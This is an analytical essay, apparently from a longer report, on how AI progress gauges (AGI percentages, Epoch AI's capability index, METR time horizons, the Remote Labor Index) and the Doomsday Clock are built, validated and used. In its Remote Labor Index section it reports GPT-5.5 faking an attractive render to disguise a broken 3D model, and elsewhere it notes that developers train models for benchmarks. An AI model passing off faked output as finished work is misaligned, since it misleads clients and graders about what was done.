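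The 88% belongs to o3, which *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* calls "the comparable model behind GPT-5 thinking". o3's ECI score of 147 supports that comparison, as it is only about two and a half months of recent progress behind GPT-5. A bigger problem is that Thompson's figures describe the whole field, including robots, on the day a model came out. By March 2023 other systems could transcribe speech and draw pictures, but GPT-4 got no marks for these abilities on the AGI score. This accounts for some of the gap between 48% and 27%.

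Fourati's 24% and the AGI score's 57% for GPT-5 come from almost the same domain scores. The gap is due to the different formulas used to combine those scores, so no new test of GPT-5 would close it.

### What 100% stands for

Thompson objected mainly that the AGI score, published in October 2025, had the wrong target. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% represents a "highly proficient" educated person who has mastered every tested area, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Thompson replied that AGI "has always been about median capabilities" and that matching experts is the mark of superintelligence. He accused Hendrycks and colleagues of raising the standard just as AI was about to meet it.

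Lowering the standard to the median human would have added few points to GPT-5's score, so it can't explain a gap of 31. GPT-5 lost 43 points, only one of them in the three domains that depend most on schooling (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics). Nearly all the others were for memory, speed, seeing and hearing. One sample memory question is what topic came up in yesterday's conversation, which a median adult can answer as well as a professor can.

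His objection about the body can't explain the gap either, because requiring physical skills makes AGI harder to reach. That should have made his percentage lower than the AGI score, but it was higher. The remaining explanation is that his points don't measure a share of any total. He adds them in response to news, and a lot of news had come out by December 2024.

People still disagree about whether AGI needs a body. Epoch AI assembled three IKEA products with deliberate mistakes and photographed the stages. Given a photo and the manual, a model had to list the steps that had gone wrong or, if there were none, give the next step. Thompson's log records a score of 80% for GPT-6 Astra. When the same model controlled robot arms, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but only 10% of insertions that required millimetre accuracy succeeded. Someone who wants to measure a mind will count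 the photo test and ignore the insertions, as Hendrycks and colleagues would, since they exclude the quality of a machine's "actuators or sensors". Someone who wants a bookcase built will count the insertions instead. Both aims are reasonable, and more data won't settle which one AGI should be measured by.

The history of the term "AGI" doesn't provide an outside check on the numbers either. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the physicist Mark Gubrud with an early definition of AGI in 1997. In March 2026, when Thompson's countdown stood at 97%, Gubrud announced that AGI had been achieved.

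Water at sea level boils at 100°C, but it isn't clear what would happen at 100% on the AGI score. Reaching 100% needn't bring mass automation, since the paper has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. An end point would mean more if its makers named an observable change that should accompany it, such as employers no longer hiring people for some kinds of desk work.

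### Why 90% needn't mean nearly there

Points on these gauges don't represent a fixed distance, so the time left can't be estimated from the pace so far, as it can on a drive. Thompson's countdown took more than three years to rise from 20% with the Transformer in August 2017 to 30% with GPT-3 in November 2020, then rose six points in a day with GPT-4.

The effort needed to gain a point varies just as much. The improvement in memory storage that Fourati imagined for GPT-5 would add three points to the AGI score and about 31 to Fourati's measure, though the research needed would be the same. That research might take one clever idea or ten years of work, and readers can't tell which from either percentage.

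The requirements for the last percentage point can also change. When Thompson moved to 99% in September 2026, he wrote that the final 1% was for assembling things in several steps "at average-human reliability". In October he wrote that it depended on a single demonstration, which could come years before that level of reliability.

### Predicting how long a task a model can do

The ECI has no end point to justify, but it should predict something outside itself. The best-known test of this uses METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* randomly chose about 60% of the models for which METR had a time horizon and fitted a straight line relating their capability to the logarithm of their time horizon. It then used the line to predict the time horizons of the other 40%.

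The predictions had an R² of 0.85. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact, 0 if the predictions are no better than giving every model the average, and negative if they are worse than that. The fitted line was:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which has a raw capability of 2.65, and about four minutes for GPT-4, which has 1.60. The time horizon doubles with every 0.19 raw units, or about four and a half ECI points, which is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five.

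For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with single benchmarks in place of the index.

| Predictor | R² on the test models |
|---|---|
| Combined capability score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97, with about ten models in all |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench | Below zero |

Six of the 18 benchmarks beat the combined score, but none of those six had more than 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the combined score had. With so few points, a close fit to a line can be luck. The two negative results are also a warning about small samples, because SWE-Bench Verified should have been one of the better predictors. It tests software repair, which is much closer to METR's tasks than GPQA's science questions are. The combined score's result is only somewhat firmer, since it rests on about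 ten models, 40% of about 26.

The random split also made the test easier. A model from early 2024 in the test group probably had models from 2023 and late 2024 in the fitting group, so predicting it only required interpolating between them. Someone using the ECI to forecast needs it to work for models newer than any in the fit. Fitting the line to the older 60% of models and predicting the newer 40% would have tested this.

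### Two lines that both go up

The most serious weakness is that capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so they could correlate even if they measured unrelated things.

A standard formula estimates how much of a correlation is left once date is taken out:

remaining correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, and a and b are the respective correlations of these two series with release date. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to an r of about 0.92. The result depends heavily on a and b.

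| Correlation of each series with date | R² that date alone would produce | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

If the top row is right, a model with an unusually high ECI for its release date would nearly always have an unusually long time horizon too. If the bottom row is right, knowing the ECI would add very little to a guess based on release date. Krakauer's figures for single benchmarks correspond to correlations with date of 0.69 to 0.85. But METR mostly tests leading models, whose results correlate more closely with release date than those of models in general, so the middle row may be closer to the truth.

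The single benchmarks had the same advantage from date, so the combined score's lead over GPQA Diamond is better evidence than its 0.85. That lead suggests that combining tests helps, though the combined score and GPQA Diamond were tested on different sets of models.

Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. This shared acceleration is more informative than a shared rise, because two unrelated measures can easily both rise but are less likely to accelerate at the same time. But Lewis's point about tests that happened to suit reasoning models may apply to both measures, and a single shared acceleration could be a coincidence.

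Comparing models released at about the same time removes the trend. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 allow a small comparison of this kind, since they came out within a month of one another in late 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours. That is almost twice the prediction, and it equals the figure predicted for Gemini 3 Pro, even though Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest prediction of the three.

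An error of that size matters a great deal to someone choosing between the three, but little over three years in which time horizons doubled many times. It is in the direction that Burnham's "Claudiness" would suggest, since Claude models tend to be better at long computer tasks than their general level implies, and METR's tasks are mostly software. But this comparison covers only one model, and METR's estimates for tasks of several hours are imprecise.

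### Running out of tasks

It is harder to check whether the link still holds in 2026, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the models. Anthropic now publishes its own version of the ECI, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked for both METR and Epoch AI, compares values read off Anthropic's chart with METR's results. For the 50% time horizon, the fit had an R² above 0.99.

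That figure is less impressive than it looks, as the fit described models that had already been used to draw the line. The post's predictions for two newer models are a proper test:

| Model | Predicted 50% time horizon | Predicted 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR's longest task at the time took people 30 hours, and very few took more than 16, so METR could not have confirmed a predicted time horizon of 40 hours even if it was exactly right. The time horizons predicted for 80% success are short enough to check, and the post recommends using them. By July, Rob Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models had effectively reached the limit of what METR could measure.

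Since 2025, ECI scores have risen beyond the evidence available to check them. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about one raw unit above GPT-5's, and the 2025 formula converts it to a task length of roughly 120 hours, or three working weeks. That figure is only an extrapolation, because it is four times as long as METR's longest task that spring and Epoch AI has changed the scale since 2025.

Even a correct time horizon is easy to misread. Wiblin points out that the people METR times are new to the code they work on, and that an employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts would help with the second group,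 but an employer would still need staff for the third.

### Work that a client would pay for

Software is also unusual in that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests models on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center's paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer. Current models finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music. A time horizon for this work would be meaningless, so the ECI's link with METR's results covers only software work.

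The best model's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, up to July 2026. The ECI was rising too, so the two measures agree on the trend over time. They agree much less on how competing models compare. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. On the Remote Labor Index, the standard version of GPT-5.5 succeeded 6.3% of the time and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The published rates fit a set of 240 projects, which would mean 15 successes against 38, too large a difference to be luck.

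Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and GPT-5.5 had $50, although the Center for AI Safety chose the amounts so that few projects would hit the limit. The Pro version might also have done better than the standard one. Even so, a reader could not have predicted from a gap of less than one index point that one model might do more than twice as much acceptable work as the other.

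The center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI model. It set the AI judge's threshold so that the overall acceptance rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, but the AI judge then accepted far too much of the newer models' work. This result is relevant to every measure that relies on automated grading.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
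| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results. Its scores could therefore be used to rank models, but not to say how much work AI can do. The scores were inflated partly because better models produce more convincing failures. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

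### Two-thirds of the marks, none of the jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compared leading models with Epoch AI's staff by giving the models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning a research project. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, with an average of 65% of the marks. They were also the top two models on the ECI at the time.

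Yet all six models in Hong's test a month later fell short of the standard for an employee. Both results can be true, because a report with sound analysis and a clear chart might earn most of the marks even if it contained an invented figure that kept a manager from publishing it. The Remote Labor Index also counts only finished work, which helps explain why its percentages are so much lower than 65%.

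Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of practical results. Benchmark makers usually set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not models from people. They choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to do them, whereas much of a job is finding out what needs doing.

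A model's usefulness can also change suddenly while an index rises steadily. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop, and two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. The ECI shows no matching jump. Wiblin attributes the change to models becoming less likely to fail at any single step of a long job. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. A small improvement per step can therefore make a tool that wasted people's time start saving it, and the ECI doesn't show where this happens.

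Tests of practical work support the relative weakness at software that Epoch AI's subject indexes showed for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 new professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. It came first overall but was again weak at software engineering. Different people wrote those tasks for a different purpose, so the weakness is probably real. Epoch AI's separate software score would have been more useful than either overall score to a buyer who needed a programmer.

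### Whether the tests measure what their names say

An index can't be more valid than the benchmarks in it, unless their faults cancel out. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers looked for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test of "reasoning", for instance, measures reasoning.

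| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first figure makes the benchmarks look better defined than they are, because almost half of the definitions were contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 53.4% is also a lenient count, because the reviewers included cases where the authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want.

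Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a sound exam can become a poor benchmark. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it handles large numbers, which language models have had trouble with. This isn't a problem when the exam is used for its original purpose, because the students who enter can already multiply.

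The review is limited because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and because its sample ends in 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks in today's indices came out. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also choose which tests to include, so those tests may be better than average. But neither organization can fix a benchmark that doesn't measure the ability it is named for.

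Psychologists check whether a test measures what its label says by seeing which other tests it agrees with. Two tests of reasoning should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For tests of capability, the labels made little difference to which tests agreed. A reasoning test often correlated as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test.

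This agreement suits the ECI but is a problem for an index made of named abilities, whose separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may measure the same thing. However, the 53 models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and very large models beat very small ones at nearly everything. Comparing models of similar size might have shown clearer differences between the labels.

Some tests appear to be mislabeled. BBQ asks questions designed to reveal social bias, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that this score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, so a model may do well on BBQ mainly because it reasons well. Tests that shared a safety label often agreed only weakly, so a safety index that averaged them would be hard to interpret.

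In some cases, benchmarks with the same type of question or scoring agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. An index with many multiple-choice tests may therefore partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Answers seen in advance

A test is no longer valid for a model that has already seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and old exams are available, and some also train them on questions very similar to those in the tests. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks reused human exams or other existing material, which makes it more likely that models have seen the answers.

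The ECI's published curves allow a rough estimate of how much memorised answers inflate a model's measured capability. Suppose a model would score 50% on a benchmark without having seen any answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It would have solved half of those anyway, so its score rises to 60%. On ARC-AGI, that increase raises the model's implied capability by about two ECI points. On WeirdML, which has a shallower curve, it adds about five points, or more than four months of progress at the recent rate. The published index combines dozens of benchmarks, so one leaked benchmark would barely change it. Training for many benchmarks at once would change it much more, because the errors would all raise the index.

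Researchers can measure the effect of seeing test material in training by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score falls. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model's training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws discovered between June and August 2026.

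New questions protect against memorised answers, but the test can still be too narrow. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, another test of the same skill. Fourati's use of ARC-AGI-2 to support GPT-5's 24% has a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra had reached 98.6% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, by September 2026, according to Thompson's log. By the same reasoning, that score would make it almost an AGI, even if it could not remember earlier conversations.

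## What the Doomsday Clock measures and what it has changed

The Doomsday Clock shows that a gauge can become famous without passing any test against outside evidence. It uses no benchmarks or formula, yet it has lasted almost 80 years, and IMD borrowed its design for the AI Safety Clock. It has also had far longer than any gauge of AI to change opinion or policy, if one alarming number can do that.

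### From a magazine cover to a yearly verdict

Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Their newsletter became a magazine in 1947, with a first cover designed by Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a physicist who had worked on the bomb. She first considered using the symbol for uranium. The scientists' arguments about the bomb gave her a sense of urgency, according to the Bulletin's FAQ, reprinted by Middle East Transparent. She drew a clock to suggest that little time was left to control atomic weapons. She set it to seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

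A scale can still work if its starting point is arbitrary. Epoch AI also chose the ECI's anchors, but the two anchors together fix the size of a point. The Clock has an end point, midnight, but nothing fixes how much danger a minute represents.

Until he died in 1973, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided every move of the hand after consulting colleagues. The Bulletin's directors then took over. Its Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, now makes the decision. They consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*, Khalid describes attending one of the Science and Security Board's meetings in Chicago in November. The Bulletin announces the board's decision in January.

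A Bulletin representative explained in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that the experts must "set aside all nuance" and judge whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. They use qualitative and quantitative information, according to a Bulletin text in NukeWatch's *The Doomsday Datavisualizations*. But they don't calculate a probability of catastrophe, and they have no formula for converting warheads or degrees of warming into seconds. Their judgment can justify moving the hand forward or back, but it can't show whether to move it by one second or one minute.

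### From 17 minutes to 85 seconds

The Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 of them toward midnight. These are some of the main settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 3 minutes | The first Soviet nuclear test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, missiles and bombers taken off high alert |
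| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear war, climate change, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and leaders rejecting negotiations and institutions |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders failing to change course despite clear signs of danger |
| January 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive and nationalistic major powers, collapsing international agreements |

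All eight moves since 2010 have been toward midnight. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026), so the current setting does not reflect any AI developments since the start of 2026.

AI has counted toward the clock's setting since 2015, according to The New York Review of Books. The 2025 statement added AI's growing use on the battlefield and in social media. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) mostly describes AI as making other dangers worse. AI could help somebody design a pathogen that people have no defence against, or spread false information that makes it harder for the public to deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The Bulletin objects that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, and that the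 Trump administration revoked an earlier order on AI safety. It asks the three countries to discuss rules for military AI, above all in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

The main statement attributes the four-second move to a failure of political leadership and doesn't mention AGI. Nobody can tell how many of those seconds are due to AI, so the Clock can't be used to check IMD's setting of 18 minutes.

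### The week the hand stood still

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) notes that he did not know about Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. Will Boisvert's *Fear and Time* contrasts the Clock's 1962 setting with that of January 2015, when it stood at three minutes even though disarmament treaties had cut the number of warheads to a fraction of its Cold War peak.

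The Bulletin replies, in a list of questions that Middle East Transparent reprinted, that people knew too little during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the hand back to 12 minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch gave a better defence. He wanted the Clock to reflect basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age, and to ignore the ups and downs of the power struggle. A crisis lasting less than two weeks can pass without changing that underlying danger.

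That explains why the hand didn't move in October. However, a one-in-three chance of war is also evidence of how dangerous the world already was when the crisis began, and the Bulletin has never revised the seven minutes it chose in 1960. Epoch AI lets new results change old ECI scores, but the Clock's past settings stay fixed. They record what the Bulletin believed at the time, which makes them a poor guide to which years were the most dangerous.

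### One hand for several dangers

The Clock was about nuclear war until 2007, when the board also began to count climate change and dangers from the life sciences and other new technologies. The 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight therefore covers more kinds of disaster than the 1953 setting of two minutes. Counting more kinds of disaster puts the same world closer to midnight, which makes it hard to accept the Bulletin's claim that the world is now closer to catastrophe than ever before.

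The dangers also work on different timescales. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, while climate change does its damage over decades. The representative who spoke to Esquire Singapore acknowledged that a climate scientist probably knows very little about neurology, and said the solution was for experts to debate the issues together. Debate may well improve the judgement, but as with IMD's clock, readers still can't work out the separate assessments behind the single setting.

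The Bulletin's stronger argument for combining the dangers in one clock setting is that they have a common cause. Its 2026 statement describes a winner-takes-all rivalry that undermines cooperation on nuclear weapons, climate, biotechnology and AI, and in 2020 it called information warfare a "threat multiplier". If leaders who won't negotiate about missiles also won't negotiate about emissions, a single setting might track their willingness to cooperate fairly well. The board could test this political claim by publishing a separate setting for each danger and seeing whether the settings moved together.

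### Running out of minutes

When the hand stood at three minutes to midnight, a critic in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* noted that the Bulletin could move it back a long way but had little room to move it forward, and wondered whether it would have to start "inching forward in seconds". The Bulletin began using seconds a few years later. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) attributes this to a need to address rapid global changes. Lack of room is at least as good an explanation, since the hand had reached two minutes by 2018.

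The scale has also failed at the other end, because Langsdorf's design showed only the last part of the hour. In 1991 the directors had to put the hand outside that range to set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight.

Changing the unit from minutes to seconds has made the moves impossible to compare. The hand moved back seven minutes in 1991 and forward four seconds in 2026. The first move was 105 times as large, but presumably nobody on the board thinks the danger changed 105 times as much. In 2025 the Bulletin explained that, so close to midnight, even a one-second move should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. On this reading, a second means more now than it did in 1991, so it makes no sense to add up the moves or calculate their average speed.

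### A metaphor that people read as a measurement

Creative Bloq's *Is the Doomsday Clock the most important design of our time?* accepts that the Clock is subjective and asks what "85 seconds to midnight" means, but defends it as a metaphor that was never meant to predict when a catastrophe would happen or to give exact odds. The Bulletin had already taken this position in 1949, when it told readers that it was not advising them to expect atomic bombs within a month or a year, but that they had reason to be "deeply alarmed".

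Describing the Clock as a metaphor is a good answer to the complaint that it isn't a forecast, but the Bulletin often makes claims that a metaphor can't support. Its 2026 statement calls the Clock an "indicator of the world's vulnerability". In 2020 it described the international situation as more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War, which is a comparison between two periods that must be either true or false.

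No outcome can show whether such comparisons are right. Even a stated probability would be hard to check, because the disaster has never happened. If the risk of catastrophe had been 1% a year since 1947, the chance of avoiding one for 79 years would have been 0.99⁷⁹, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The world's survival is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is weak evidence for choosing between two risks that differ by a factor of ten. The Bulletin doesn't give a probability, so its critics can't use the world's survival to prove it wrong.

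Like IMD, the board could still earn trust by making checkable predictions about smaller events, such as whether a country will resume explosive nuclear tests within a year.

### What the Clock has done for coverage

The Clock is famous. The Clash, The Who and Iron Maiden referred to it or its minutes to midnight in songs in the early 1980s, and it appears throughout the graphic novel *Watchmen*. In the television drama *Madam Secretary*, the Secretary of State tries to talk the Bulletin out of moving the hand before an election. The Bulletin reports that the Clock draws more daily visitors than anything else on its website, and that over half of the site's visitors come from outside the United States. News organisations cover the announcement each January, and Talker News was already writing about the 2027 setting in September 2026.

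It is easier to show that the Clock is famous than that it increases coverage of the dangers themselves. A January story about the Clock may replace another story about nuclear weapons, and big moves tend to follow events that fill the news anyway. Coverage of nuclear war in early 2023 would have been heavy even without the move to 90 seconds, because Russia had invaded Ukraine. A fairer test would use years in which the Clock did not move. Researchers could count stories about nuclear risk that do not mention the Clock in the weeks before and after the announcement. A rise would suggest that the Clock had increased coverage of nuclear risk beyond stories about the Clock itself.

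### What it has done to beliefs and behaviour

People who think the world may end soon have less reason to save. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested this idea by adding the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard equation for private saving in the United States. The threat had a large and statistically significant effect, whether he measured it by the Clock's setting or by the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. He didn't regard the tests as conclusive.

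Slemrod's equation treats the Clock as a measure of fear, not as its cause, so Americans might have saved just as little in the early 1980s if the magazine had never existed. The sample was also small. The hand had moved only 11 times by 1984, and anything else that changed in the same years could have produced the same pattern. From 1991 to 1998, the Clock was further from midnight than ever before, which should have encouraged saving according to the theory, but the personal saving rate in the United States fell. Rising share prices may have outweighed any effect of the Clock.

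A study that doesn't involve the Clock gives better evidence that fear of nuclear war itself affects saving. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod analysed telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Comparing people at the same time avoids mistaking two coinciding trends for cause and effect, but people who worry about war may differ from others in ways the surveys missed.

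A more recent study shows how a slow-moving index can mislead. The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced that two of its researchers, Sinclair and Silbersweig, had compared the Clock's settings with American death rates. When the Clock was closer to midnight, death rates were higher for Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, and lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes. Sinclair called the study a first step with limitations. Most likely, the Clock and the death rates changed over the same period for separate reasons. Since 1991 the hand has moved mostly toward midnight, while the population has aged and treatments for cancer and HIV have improved.

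### Whether fear makes people give up

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that apocalyptic warnings can do harm, partly because people who expect the end of the world see no point in making sacrifices to prevent it. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes a passage in which he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

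The survey doesn't show that pessimism made them selfish. Someone can agree with that statement and also vote for disarmament, and respondents answered only once, so nobody can tell which belief came first. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes newer research suggesting that the details of people's beliefs, such as whether they expect a religious prophecy to come true or an environmental collapse, help predict whether they want to prevent a global threat or ignore it.

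Experiments could show whether the Clock itself changes people's attitudes or behaviour, but they are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other frightening messages, known as fear appeals. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and co-authors combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, that compared a fear appeal with a milder message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so an average person who saw one would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, which is strong evidence against the general claim that fear numbs people.

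The research on fear appeals is weaker evidence that the Clock works. Fear appeals worked better when they told people they could do something effective, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Much of this research is about health, where people can often act quickly, for example by booking a vaccination the same day. The Clock's 2026 statement recommends four courses of action, all for governments, and asks citizens only to insist that their leaders take the lead. Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, said in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" could induce paralysis. The Clock's failure to give people anything specific to do seems a more serious weakness than its use of fear.

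One way to improve the Clock would be to add practical advice. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* reports a survey experiment on a diverse national sample of Americans, in which messages about preparing for a nuclear attack worked best as infographics. The Clock is also a simple picture, which may help, but the infographics were about preparedness and a clock face contains no advice. The Bulletin's representative told Esquire Singapore that some people write in to complain that the Bulletin is scaring their children, while others thank it for acknowledging their worries. Such letters show that the Clock affects some readers' feelings, but not whether any of those readers acted on them.

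### What it has done to policy

Policy has clearly changed the Clock. The hand moved back after the test ban treaty of 1963, the arms limitation treaties of 1972, the ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and the START cuts of 1991. It is much harder to show that the Clock has changed policy, because its settings would correlate with treaties even if it only followed events.

The Bulletin's own history doesn't credit the Clock with any of these agreements. It attributes the 1987 treaty to the leadership of Reagan and Gorbachev and to public opposition in Western Europe to American nuclear weapons. For the calmer years before 1960, it credits scientists who started joint projects such as the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and American researchers could meet. The Clock may have helped recruit protesters or bring scientists together, but showing that would take evidence such as diaries,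 minutes or interviews in which the people involved explain what persuaded them.

*A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori, 2010) uses the theory of securitization, which studies how speakers persuade an audience to treat an issue as a threat to survival. Vuori treats the Clock's resets as attempts to do this, or to undo it when the hand moved back. The scientists appealed to reason in their written arguments and used the symbol to appeal to people's feelings. Vuori concludes that an image can help or hinder such an attempt, but doubts that an image alone could make something a security issue if institutions didn't already treat it as one. Governments already had ministries, treaties and armies concerned with nuclear weapons in 1947. If Vuori is right, a clock would have been less able to make a security issue of a danger that no institution yet handled.

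Recent experience is discouraging for the Clock's supporters. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin complains that major powers became more aggressive "rather than heed this warning" of the year before. They might have behaved even worse without the warning, and one year is too little evidence to tell. Jon Kelvey, in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*, rates the Clock's effectiveness as "so-so" but adds that this may not be the point. Effectiveness does matter, though, if the Bulletin wants to persuade governments, which its statements address by name.

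Even if an alarm changes policy, the change may be for the worse. Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fears of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that didn't exist. The Doomsday Clock can't have contributed much to that alarm, because the Bulletin moved the hand away from midnight in 1960 and 1963. But the example shows that frightened governments may build more weapons instead of negotiating, and the Clock's setting doesn't indicate which response is better.

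## What AI gauges have done to opinion and policy

A gauge can affect policy through the public, as the Doomsday Clock is meant to, if voters see a striking figure and press their governments to act. Officials and companies can also use a gauge directly in their decisions. Direct use is easier to document, because a company that relies on an index usually writes down how. The best-documented case for AI gauges is Anthropic, which began using its own version of the ECI in a safety evaluation in April 2026.

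### What happens to the error bars

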